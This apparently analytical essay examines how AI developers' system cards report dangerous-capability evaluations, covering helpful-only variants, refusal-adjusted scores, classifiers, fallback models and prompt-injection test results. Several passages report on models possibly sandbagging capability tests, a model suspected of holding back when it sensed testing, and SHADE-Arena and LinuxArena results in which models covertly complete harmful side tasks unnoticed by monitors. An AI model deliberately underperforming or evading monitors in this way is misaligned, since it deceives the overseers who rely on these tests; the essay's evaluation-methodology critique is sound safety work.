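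Reporting the highest score from several snapshots raises the result even when the snapshots are equally capable. If the scores of five equally capable snapshots vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest will on average be about 4.7 points above their true level. This bias is reasonable for a developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability, because it errs towards caution. But it makes two models harder to compare, since the one with more snapshots has more chances to score well. The best results on different tests may also come from different snapshots, in which case no single snapshot achieved them all.

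### Which version the Opus 4.6 decision rested on

Anthropic based its formal decision on the capabilities of the release candidates and on trends during training. At the time, it matched safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASL), and it released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. For biological weapons, it had to decide whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, which would have required ASL-4. The automated tests had become too easy to rule this out, so Anthropic relied primarily on red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help, and on uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model.

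These studies take longer than automated tests, and Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. The main evidence on biological weapons therefore came from a version that differed from the released model in both its refusals and its stage of training. The company says that automated test scores make it confident that the earlier snapshot had comparable risk-relevant capabilities. That check is less reassuring where the tests are too easy, because two strong models can get similar scores even if their capabilities differ. But not every score was near the maximum; the best snapshot scored 0.483 on a difficult multiple-choice virology test.

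The uplift results also left a wide margin. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those using the model averaged 6.6 critical failures out of 18, and Anthropic would have been unable to rule out level 4 if they had averaged fewer than 1.8. A somewhat stronger final snapshot would probably not have closed that gap. The comparison with the previous model is less secure because the Opus 4.5 group, which averaged 5.6 failures, had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had three.

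The configuration used in a second trial is somewhat unclear. Anthropic had twenty molecular biologists write reports on novel biological workflows, and those with the model scored roughly twice as high as those without it. According to the trial description, they used the model through claude.ai. Anthropic states elsewhere in the card that it ran uplift trials on a helpful-only version, so it presumably offered that version there. If participants had used the ordinary product instead, its refusals or classifiers could have reduced the help they received.

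Anthropic based its decision about the automation of AI research mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, because most of the tests for this capability had also become too easy for the model. At first, five respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could after three months of better tooling. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It does not mention questioning the other eleven, whose answers were reassuring, so the final count of zero is less convincing than it looks. The staff were presumably judging the model they used at work, whereas the biological judgement depended on a helpful-only variant. One system card can therefore contain two decisions about the same model that are based on different configurations.

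Outside testers worked with another version. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot for three working days, which he considers enough only for limited automated tests. He thinks Anthropic was right to release the model under level 3, but that its process for making such decisions is breaking down.

### The check for refusals and sandbagging

Taking the highest score across snapshots protects against one weak snapshot, but not against every snapshot underperforming on purpose. Anthropic therefore randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of Opus 4.6, drawn from two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each transcript for sandbagging, which covered refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered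 them. It gave a separate score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grading wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the concern score was at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

If the grader had caught every case, finding none in 1,000 would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Anthropic does not estimate how many cases the grader might miss or report how many refusals were in the sample. According to a footnote, when Anthropic had run an evaluation on a helpful-only model, it sampled only that model's transcripts. This is sensible for checking the scores, but the sample could not show whether the final model held back on those evaluations. The helpful-only and final versions of a model can differ in this respect, as those of Opus 4.5 did.

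Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model got worse during training, which might indicate that it had learned to hide an ability. A task counted if the 30th-percentile result from an earlier snapshot beat the 70th-percentile result from a later one. Eight of about 200 tasks with enough data met this test.

| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were close to the maximum, and the tasks were easy to cheat on |
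| Three on weapons | Later safety-trained snapshots often refused; the helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly |
| One on cybersecurity | A quirk of the model's behaviour in shorter contexts |
| Two on weapons | Unclear, but probably harmless variation |

Without the helpful-only snapshot, Anthropic might have mistaken increasing refusals for declining ability on the three tasks with refusals. The results on the last two tasks are harder to interpret, because refusals were rare and the company's explanation rests on what it calls a cursory investigation.

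Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could escape these checks if the model never stated its intention. It considers this unlikely for current models, since one that sandbagged consistently would probably mention the plan sometimes. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can count on models to keep revealing such plans, and suspects they would stop when the danger became serious. He would rather compare dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. A model that does well in ordinary virology but poorly on closely related weapons questions should be investigated further. The same comparison can reveal damage from retraining, but it can't distinguish a damaged variant from a deceptive one when both do badly across the field.

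### Anthropic's later cards

Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, one set of capability tests could serve both. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes its overall risk assessment as a test of Mythos 5.1, and it used its judgement of that model's biological capabilities when choosing the safeguards for Fable 5.1. This order makes sense because the external blocks on Fable would hide what the weights can do. But "Mythos 5.1" is the name of a product that still has refusal training, so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether a biology result came from the version that vetted customers use or from a helpful-only variant.

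The executive summary gives no scores for its decisions on weapons and AI research, so readers have no figures to identify as maxima or averages. The influence-campaign results are medians from a helpful-only variant. A median describes a typical run, but an attacker who can try repeatedly cares more about the best run, so these medians are a less cautious measure than the Opus 4.6 maxima.

For Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic based its judgement about novel biological weapons partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This seems a reasonable shortcut for two models of similar ability, but any weakness in the elicitation of Mythos 5.1 could now affect both decisions. Readers assessing Opus 5.5 therefore need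 to know which version of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic tested.

An early snapshot can also overstate what the released model can do. thezvi noted that the version of Mythos 5.2 METR tested before the November 2026 release was better at AI research than the released version. Overstating a capability is the safer mistake if the aim is to rule it out, but it could mislead someone measuring progress between releases.

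### OpenAI's helpful-only results

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is unusually clear about which model versions were used in some external biology tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking dated 13 July 2025 and a helpful-only variant dated 26 July. It ran each benchmark ten times and reported the averages.

| Benchmark | Safety-trained model | Helpful-only variant |
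|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% |
| The same test, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% |

The helpful-only variant scored lower on four of the five benchmarks. The gap on World Class Biology is small enough to be chance, but the other three are much larger than the variation between runs would explain. The models rarely or never refused these questions, so the variant's willingness to answer gave it no advantage. It had probably lost some ability in retraining, although the different dates mean the two versions may also come from different points in development. The helpful-only variant of OpenAI's earlier model o3 also scored lower on three of the four benchmarks that SecureBio gave to both versions. Together with the o1 results,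 this suggests that OpenAI's method of removing refusals regularly reduced performance.

This matters more for the tests that only the variant answered. With mitigations in place, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form evaluations, so all the evidence about its ability on those tasks came from the helpful-only variant. On a laboratory automation task, the variant scored 0.15, compared with 0.22 for human experts. If retraining weakened it as much on this task as on the pathogen benchmark, the model might have matched the experts without that retraining. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, but readers have to compare the two columns to see that the variant may be one reason.

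The shortfall probably did not affect OpenAI's decision. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the associated safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A developer that assumes high capability as a precaution does not need a perfect variant. The shortfall would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had used the same scores to argue that the model was safe without safeguards.

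OpenAI's cyber results show that elicitation can go wrong without any retraining. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini outperformed gpt-5-thinking on simulated network attacks, and OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model tended to make shorter attempts. If so, the larger model's score understates what it could do if someone made it work for longer.

When a card mentions a helpful-only model, the developer may have used that model to run or grade a test of another model. OpenAI used a pre-mitigation version of its earlier model o1-preview to grade answers to questions about biological threats. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 to conduct and score thousands of simulated conversations that tested the behaviour of Opus 4.6. These choices are sensible because a grader that refuses to read dangerous material is of no use.

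In 2026 OpenAI also used looser terms, such as "reduced safeguards" for the models in the Hugging Face incident and "without production safeguards" for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both phrases could describe a model that still had its refusal training, and they identify a version less precisely than the dated labels from 2025.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Helpful-only training makes a model comply with dangerous requests, but does not make it better at the tasks themselves. An attacker with money and expertise could train a model both to comply and to perform the tasks better. In August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI published a study that tried to estimate how much such an attacker might achieve.

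In a method it called malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model was trained on tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it was trained in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

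The maliciously fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. The fine-tuned model may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models, but the increase was not substantial. OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

### Behaviour and safeguards

Because these tests remove refusals, they can't show how the shipped model behaves. On the three weapons tasks where later safety-trained snapshots of Opus 4.6 kept refusing, the highest score came from a version that did not refuse, so publishing only that score would hide the refusals. Models with similar capabilities can also behave differently. Opus 5.5 is close to Mythos 5.1 in ability but had the lowest refusal rate in the agent tests.

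The results also can't show whether safeguards hold, since the variant runs without them. But the results can help a developer decide how strict the safeguards should be. Because of Opus 5.5's capabilities, Anthropic temporarily gave its cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block.

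## Correcting the scores of safety-trained models for refusals

Building a helpful-only variant takes effort and can damage the abilities that testers want to measure. A developer can avoid both problems by testing the safety-trained model itself and recalculating its score to allow for the questions it refused. Developers can calculate this refusal-adjusted score in more than one way, and the choice of method can determine whether a new model looks weaker or stronger than the last one.

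### Three scores from one set of answers

Suppose a test has N questions, of which the model answers C correctly and refuses R. It gets the rest wrong. The tester can report any of these scores:

- C/N, the raw score, which treats every refusal as a failure
- (C + R)/N, which treats every refusal as a success
- C/(N − R), which leaves refusals out and gives the accuracy on answered questions

The raw score records what the model did when asked, but using it to estimate ability requires assuming that the model would have got every refused question wrong. That is too harsh on a multiple-choice test, where even random guessing gets some answers right. Counting refusals as successes requires assuming that the model would have got all of those questions right. Using the score on answered questions requires assuming that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. This is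 reasonable if refusals fall evenly on easy and hard questions, but refusal training targets dangerous topics, and questions on those may well be harder than the rest.

All three scores have the form (C + pR)/N, where p is the share of refused questions that the model would have answered correctly. The raw score sets p to 0, the second score sets it to 1, and the third sets it to the model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Nobody can observe p without getting the model to answer those refused questions. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is R/N, the refusal rate, so the choice of formula matters much more for a model that refuses 30% of the questions than for one that refuses 2%.

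Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Raw score | Refusals as successes | Answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| Newer model | 55 | 25 | 20 | 55% | 80% | 73% |

The raw score falls by 5 points from the older model to the newer one, while the other two scores rise by 15 and 10. The older model's ability could be anywhere from 60% to 65% and the newer model's anywhere from 55% to 80%, so the test results don't show which is more capable. If p is the same for both models, they tie when p is 25%, the expected score from random guessing on four-option questions. To work this out, a reader needs R as well as a score for each model.

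### OpenAI's adjustment for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a raw and an adjusted score for each of the four tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology. For the adjusted score, OpenAI uses probes (in machine learning, usually small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to identify refusals, which it counts as successes. It calls the result a "conservative upper bound on performance".

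The tests cover practical laboratory skill, and OpenAI thinks the lack of it is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. In the virology test, the model must pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem. In ProtocolQA it must find errors in published experimental procedures, and in TroubleshootingBench it must find errors in unpublished ones. The tacit-knowledge test is multiple-choice and covers things people normally learn by doing the work. OpenAI bases the thresholds on the performance of human experts. The last column below is derived from OpenAI's two scores but is not OpenAI's own.

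| Test | Questions | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals as successes | Answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% |

The adjustment changes the outcome of only the tacit-knowledge test, where it raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it. Astra passes the virology and TroubleshootingBench thresholds on its raw scores, and misses the ProtocolQA threshold even with every refusal counted in its favour. OpenAI counts the tacit-knowledge test as passed, making three out of four, and treats Astra as having High capability as a precaution.

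OpenAI describes the method as consistent with its previous system cards, so the method predates Astra. The adjustment used to matter less, at least on some tests. In 2025, gpt-5-thinking rarely refused SecureBio's multiple-choice biology questions, so any of the three formulas would have produced nearly the same score. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High-threshold tests.

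For its Critical threshold, OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version. Most of those tests measure how closely the model's predictions match laboratory data, so a refusal would be hard to count as a success anyway.

### Are the large jumps real?

Mowshowitz thinks Astra's few large gains on the biology tests are likely artefacts of the adjustment. OpenAI largely agrees and attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training rather than to changes in what its models can do.

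The formula can easily produce such jumps. Counting refusals as successes gives the same result as subtracting the share of wrong answers from 100%, so the score rises whenever a model refuses a question it would otherwise have got wrong, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. In the invented example, both models might have scored 65% if they had answered everything. The newer model would then have answered only 10 of the 25 refused questions correctly, and its adjusted score of 80% would be 15 points too high.

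This makes the adjusted score a poor measure of progress, but it can still be a good basis for deciding on safeguards. If a model stays below a threshold even when every refusal counts as a success, as Astra did on ProtocolQA, the refusals OpenAI identified can't explain why. If only the adjusted score crosses the threshold, the developer doesn't know whether the model has the capability. OpenAI reasonably errs towards caution here, as Anthropic did in taking the highest score from several snapshots. This risks stricter safeguards than necessary and more trouble for legitimate biologists.

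### A second look at the same weights

OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026 made it possible to check one of these adjusted scores. The model is designed for biology and drug development, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or fine-tuning. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who can use it, but says the model still refuses requests for help making biological weapons.

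The "Biorisk knowledge" test in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) appears to be the tacit-knowledge test under another name, since Infobae reports the same outside partner, the same threshold and the same raw score for Astra.

| | Refusal rate | Raw score | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

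The raw score rose by 15 points without any retraining. The main difference was probably that Rosalind refused less, but a reader comparing only the raw scores could easily conclude that OpenAI had taught it a lot of biology. The adjusted score fell by 5 points, which suggests that Astra's upper bound was at least 5 points too high.

On a 60-question test, these percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals counted as successes for Astra, and 47 correct answers and 4 such refusals for Rosalind. If the two gave the same answers wherever both answered, and Rosalind refused nothing that Astra had answered, then Rosalind answered 12 of the questions Astra refused and got 9 of them (75%) right. Astra got 86% of the questions it answered right, so the refused questions may have been somewhat harder. Twelve questions are too few to establish this, and the looser setting could also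 have changed some of the other answers.

Based on this check, Astra's adjusted score was probably too high, but OpenAI's decision to treat the underlying model as roughly at expert level on this test looks reasonable. Rosalind's raw score is one correct answer short of the 80% threshold, and would reach it if Rosalind had the knowledge to answer any of the four questions still counted as refusals.

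For both models, the raw score plus the refusal rate is higher than the adjusted score. Infobae reports that the raw score uses the model's most common answer in 32 attempts. The refusal rate presumably covers all the attempts, so a question that the model refuses six times and answers correctly 26 times would add to the refusal rate and still count as correct. A developer that discloses refusals, as McCaslin and colleagues ask in STREAM, therefore needs to specify whether it counts questions or attempts.

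The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8% of the questions, so the formulas would give nearly the same score. But that model can't be used as another check on Astra, because OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

### Leaving the refusals out

SecureBio, which also tested Astra before its release, reports accuracy on answered questions. This seems a sensible compromise because it neither penalizes nor rewards refusals. SecureBio reports a score of 57.8% for Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's own virology results, apparently from the same questions, give about 60% when scored the same way. Different snapshots or settings could explain the difference. But OpenAI also reports 55.8% and 63.1%, so the card contains three scores for Astra on essentially one test, and anyone comparing Astra with another model has to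 find out which kind of score the other model received.

The compromise becomes unreliable when a model refuses most of the test. SecureBio found that, after correcting for refusals, one pre-release model beat all but two others on tests of human pathogens and molecular biology. Those two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. A model that refuses 90% of a 100-question test answers only ten questions. If it gets seven right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%, and that accounts only for chance. If the model answered those ten because they looked harmless, its accuracy on them is little evidence of how well it knows the dangerous material.

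A tester who also has a helpful-only variant can check whether the refused questions were harder than the rest, though the reliability of this check depends on the quality of the variant. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the launch candidate and a helpful-only version, which it calls "railfree".

Correcting for refusals also does not remove other differences between test runs. According to Infobae, OpenAI lowered Astra's result on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October. Astra had been able to search the web during the test, unlike the models it was compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.6%, so the correction widened Astra's shortfall from 6 points to 8.4.

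### How the upper bound can be too low

In the same assessment, OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on potential capabilities and the adjusted score an upper bound on performance. Both can be correct, because the adjusted score is meant as an upper bound only on what Astra would have scored in those runs if it had refused nothing. Better elicitation might produce a higher score.

The ceiling can be too low even for those runs, because the adjustment adds back refusals but leaves wrong answers as they are. It assumes that the model didn't know the right answer whenever it answered wrongly, which safety training can easily make false. OpenAI trains its models to give safe completions, which help with part of a request and leave out the dangerous part. A grader would probably mark such an answer to a laboratory question as incomplete. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI counts safe completions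 as successes too, so this problem doesn't arise. For the other three tests, OpenAI mentions only refusals, so some partial answers may remain among the failures. That is a particular concern for ProtocolQA, where the model writes its own answers and OpenAI relies on the adjusted score to show that Astra is below the threshold. Astra would have passed if it had known the answers to ten more of the 108 questions.

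The probes can also miss refusals. A model may respond vaguely without declining, or pick an option on a multiple-choice question without trying to work it out. If the probe doesn't recognise this as a refusal, the answer is still counted as wrong. Probes can also mistake a genuine but wrong attempt for a refusal, which raises the adjusted score.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest of these to correct for, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI ran tests in which it instructed Astra to underperform, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly.

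In the invented example, the newer model gave 20 wrong answers. Suppose it knew the right answer to 12 of those questions, of which six got safe completions, two got refusals that the probe missed and four got deliberate errors. Its true ability could then be as high as 92%, even though the supposed upper bound is 80%. The score on answered questions would be too low as well, because all 12 count as honest failures there too.

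Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sensed it was being tested in November 2026 and held back, whether or not it chose to. It scored slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High-threshold biology tests, and two leading experts found it weak at devising threats, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. He is inferring this from conflicting results, and more frequent refusals could also lower a score. OpenAI had adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well, so the model may well have refused more of the test. More refusals would explain a fall in the raw scores, but they would have raised the scores adjusted for refusals, so a fall in the adjusted scores would make his suspicion harder to dismiss.

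## Tests with classifiers, monitors and fallback models switched on or off

A refusal-adjusted score accounts for questions that the model itself declined. In a finished product, classifiers and fallback models can also change the result. The product has the same name whether or not they activate, so a score published under that name may partly reflect a filter or an older model.

### One set of weights, two names

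The clearest case is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) released in June. The two models share the same weights, as do their 5.1 successors. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), and work that could speed up frontier AI development. It lifted the relevant safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it to a small number of partners that defend critical software. In the card for the pair, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to learn what the model could do and Fable 5 to learn what the public would experience.

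This is a sensible rule, but the names are informative only if each always means the same thing. In the September card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic uses them for several different configurations:

| Part of the card | "Mythos 5.1" | "Fable 5.1" |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | API, safeguards off | No scores; treated as nearly identical to Opus 4.8 |
| Harmful requests | API, no system prompt, production classifiers off | claude.ai system prompt, production classifiers off |
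| Prompt injection | No separate results | Public version, with blocking classifiers and fallback |
| Behavioural audit with safeguards | All classifiers except the cyber ones, no fallback | All classifiers, with fallback |

The second row is the easiest to misread. In that part of the card, "Fable 5.1" means the model plus a system prompt, though the name suggests the product with its classifiers running. Anthropic explains this usage at the start of the section but does not always follow it. The main table of harmful requests has an API score in the Fable 5.1 row, and the election table has a claude.ai score in the Mythos 5.1 row. In a test of malicious coding requests, "Mythos 5.1" ran with the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic also corrected the June card two days after the release, changing "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

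In the September tables, Anthropic gives separate API results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both without a system prompt or the additional production safeguards. These appear to be two tests of the same configuration. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time and Mythos 5 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. The difference is noise, but a reader who relied on the names could easily attribute it to Fable's safeguards.

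When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they shared the same underlying model. It later tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with safeguards on, in about 720 simulated scenarios, and found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. These models are less capable, so their help is less useful to a wrongdoer, and Anthropic says that scores this low mostly reflect willingness to give slight help. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on disallowed cyber requests because it was running without cyber classifiers. The original inference was therefore roughly right, but it left out the other models in the product.

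### How often the safeguards fire

Estimates of how often fallbacks occur in ordinary use are low. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts the rate for Fable 5 at something like 5% of a typical user's queries. Puresource News reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran without any fallback. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts queries and the other counts sessions. If every session has ten queries and 5% of sessions include a fallback, the share of queries that trigger one is about 0.5% if triggers are independent, but 5% if every query in an affected session triggers one.

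Benchmarks set off the classifiers far more often, because many involve code, security or biology. The Terminal-Bench figure below comes from Digital Applied (2026), which cites the June card, and the other figures come from Anthropic.

| Test | Model | Share passed to a fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Fable 5 | 20.9% of trials |
| Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark | Fable 5 | 60% of runs |
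| The same benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 23% of runs |
| Automated attacks on a coding agent | Fable 5.1 | 95% of requests |
| The same, with a stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 64% of requests |
| Automated attacks on a computer-use agent | Fable 5.1 | 10% of requests |
| Attacks on a browser agent | Fable 5.1 | 16% of attempts |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software) with several agents | Fable 5.1 | 72% of episodes, under 1% of turns |

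Both figures in the ProgramBench row describe the same runs, but a reader given only the first would think another model had done much of the work, and one given only the second would think fallback hardly mattered. Anthropic advises using the ProgramBench scores to compare ways of organising the agents, not as absolute measures of performance. Every blocked request in these runs went to Opus 5, whereas the public product normally sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

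Classifiers can change while the model stays the same, so a configuration label needs a date. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers to cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. The new settings let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same work on compiled programs.

For a short time, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. In the original June card, Anthropic said it would limit the model's usefulness for frontier AI development without telling the user, such as by altering prompts or steering the model's internal activity. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to thezvi, the company reversed this within 48 hours, after a hostile reaction, and flagged requests now fall back visibly to Opus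 4.8. Anthropic had preferred a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which then has to be broader and catches more harmless work.

thezvi understands the motive but thinks users can't be left wondering whether someone has quietly altered their answers. The problem is at least as serious for evaluators. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research in those first days could have been testing a deliberately weakened model without any way to know it.

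### What fallback does to a score

What happens after a block depends on how the tester reaches the model. In its apps, Anthropic switches the user to an Opus model and tells them so. Through the API, the default is to block the request and return a category of reason, though a developer can turn on automatic fallback. The same weights can therefore produce three scores on the same questions. Let m be the model's score without classifiers, b the fallback model's score, and f the share of questions that the classifiers block. If the blocked questions are no harder than the others, the scores are:

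- m with classifiers off
- (1 − f)m with blocking and no fallback
- (1 − f)m + fb with fallback

If m is 60%, b is 50% and f is 20%, the scores are 60%, 48% and 58%. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, labels one of its entries for Claude Opus 5.5 "max with fallback". "Max" is the highest reasoning-effort setting, and "with fallback" means the score is of the third kind, which counts another model's answers wherever a classifier triggered the fallback. The label helps, but a reader would also need f and the other model's name to work out how much of the score belongs to Opus 5.5.

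Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Fallback is the most likely reason for most of the gap, since the weights are identical and Digital Applied attributes Fable 5's small deficit on coding tests to fallback. Chance may also have contributed, because each score has a standard error of up to 2 points. The formula is only approximate here, because a trial can fall back after Fable has done some of the work.

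The classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber evaluations, so f is close to 1. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them and publishes no separate scores. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but was tested with safeguards off, produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of Firefox. The best evidence about the public product, Fable 5.1, comes from outside testers who tried to defeat its classifiers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on it and never got a complete working exploit from it alone, although in four sessions its testers obtained one with help from a less capable second model.

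Fallback can also make a model look less safe than it is. Gray Swan ran an automated prompt-injection attacker against coding agents, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests sent to that model. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the published 9.26% is essentially a measurement of Opus 4.8. Comparing it with the 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on makes Sonnet appear about 30 times as robust as Fable 5.1.

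Finding no successes in 369 requests does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. The sample was also not random, because the classifier had removed everything that looked like cyber work, and the remaining attacks may have been weaker. Gray Swan's stronger attacker adds some evidence that Fable 5.1 is robust, since it succeeded in none of the 2,826 requests that the model answered directly. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall, which implies a success rate of almost 90% against the fallback model.

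The ranking changes again when Anthropic adds its prompt-injection probes, which inspect material from tools before the model acts on it. These are the stronger attacker's success rates, all with thinking on:

| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

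Sonnet 5 is the most robust model without probes, and Fable 5.1 is the most robust with them. The blocking classifiers were on for Fable 5.1's figure in the first column, so Anthropic's description of it as the result "without safeguards" isn't quite right. Every successful attack came through the fallback model that the classifiers had triggered.

The browser tests show a similar pattern. About 16% of attempts against Fable 5.1 involved a fallback, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The success rate was roughly 12% after a fallback and under 1% otherwise. Anthropic notes that users of Claude Cowork, the product it tested, always have probes on. With the product's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the 110 scenarios.

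On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark of known attacks, fallback made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that fell back to the older model and 4 of the 5,471 that did not, both below 0.1%. The effect of fallback depends on how well the older model handles the test, so a reader can't correct for it using the fallback rate alone.

### Tests that include a monitor

A monitor may leave a model's answers unchanged and affect only whether the model is caught. In the SHADE-Arena test, Anthropic tells a model to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work while a second model watches for it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected about 25% of the time when the monitor could not read its reasoning, and 16–17% of the time when the monitor could.

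The choice of monitor also affects the result. On LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines, Claude Mythos Preview reached 15% against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 reached 22% with thinking off and 13.9% with thinking on, but against a stronger monitor based on the newer Opus 4.8. When all of Anthropic's released models faced the same monitor, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 the stealthiest in both settings. A reader who compared 15% with 13.9% without knowing that the monitors differed might wrongly conclude that the new model is slightly worse at evading oversight.

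### The system prompt on claude.ai and in Grok 4

The near-final claude.ai system prompt improved Fable 5.1's answers on disordered eating, and it made a bigger difference in some of Anthropic's other tests of harmful requests.

| Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |
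| Appropriate conduct in long conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

On single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 had the lowest API score of the five Claude models in the comparison, but on claude.ai its score was within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best. Someone could therefore accurately describe the model as either the worst or nearly the best, depending on which score they cited.

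Anthropic had revised the prompt shortly before launch to address weaknesses on self-harm, including a tendency to acknowledge it as a way of coping. Businesses that build on the API don't automatically get that revision, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards. The 60% in the table, which has a margin of error of 14 points, is the better estimate of what users would experience if those businesses added none. The claude.ai column isn't a full test of claude.ai, because Anthropic switched off its real-time probes and offline monitoring in both tests.

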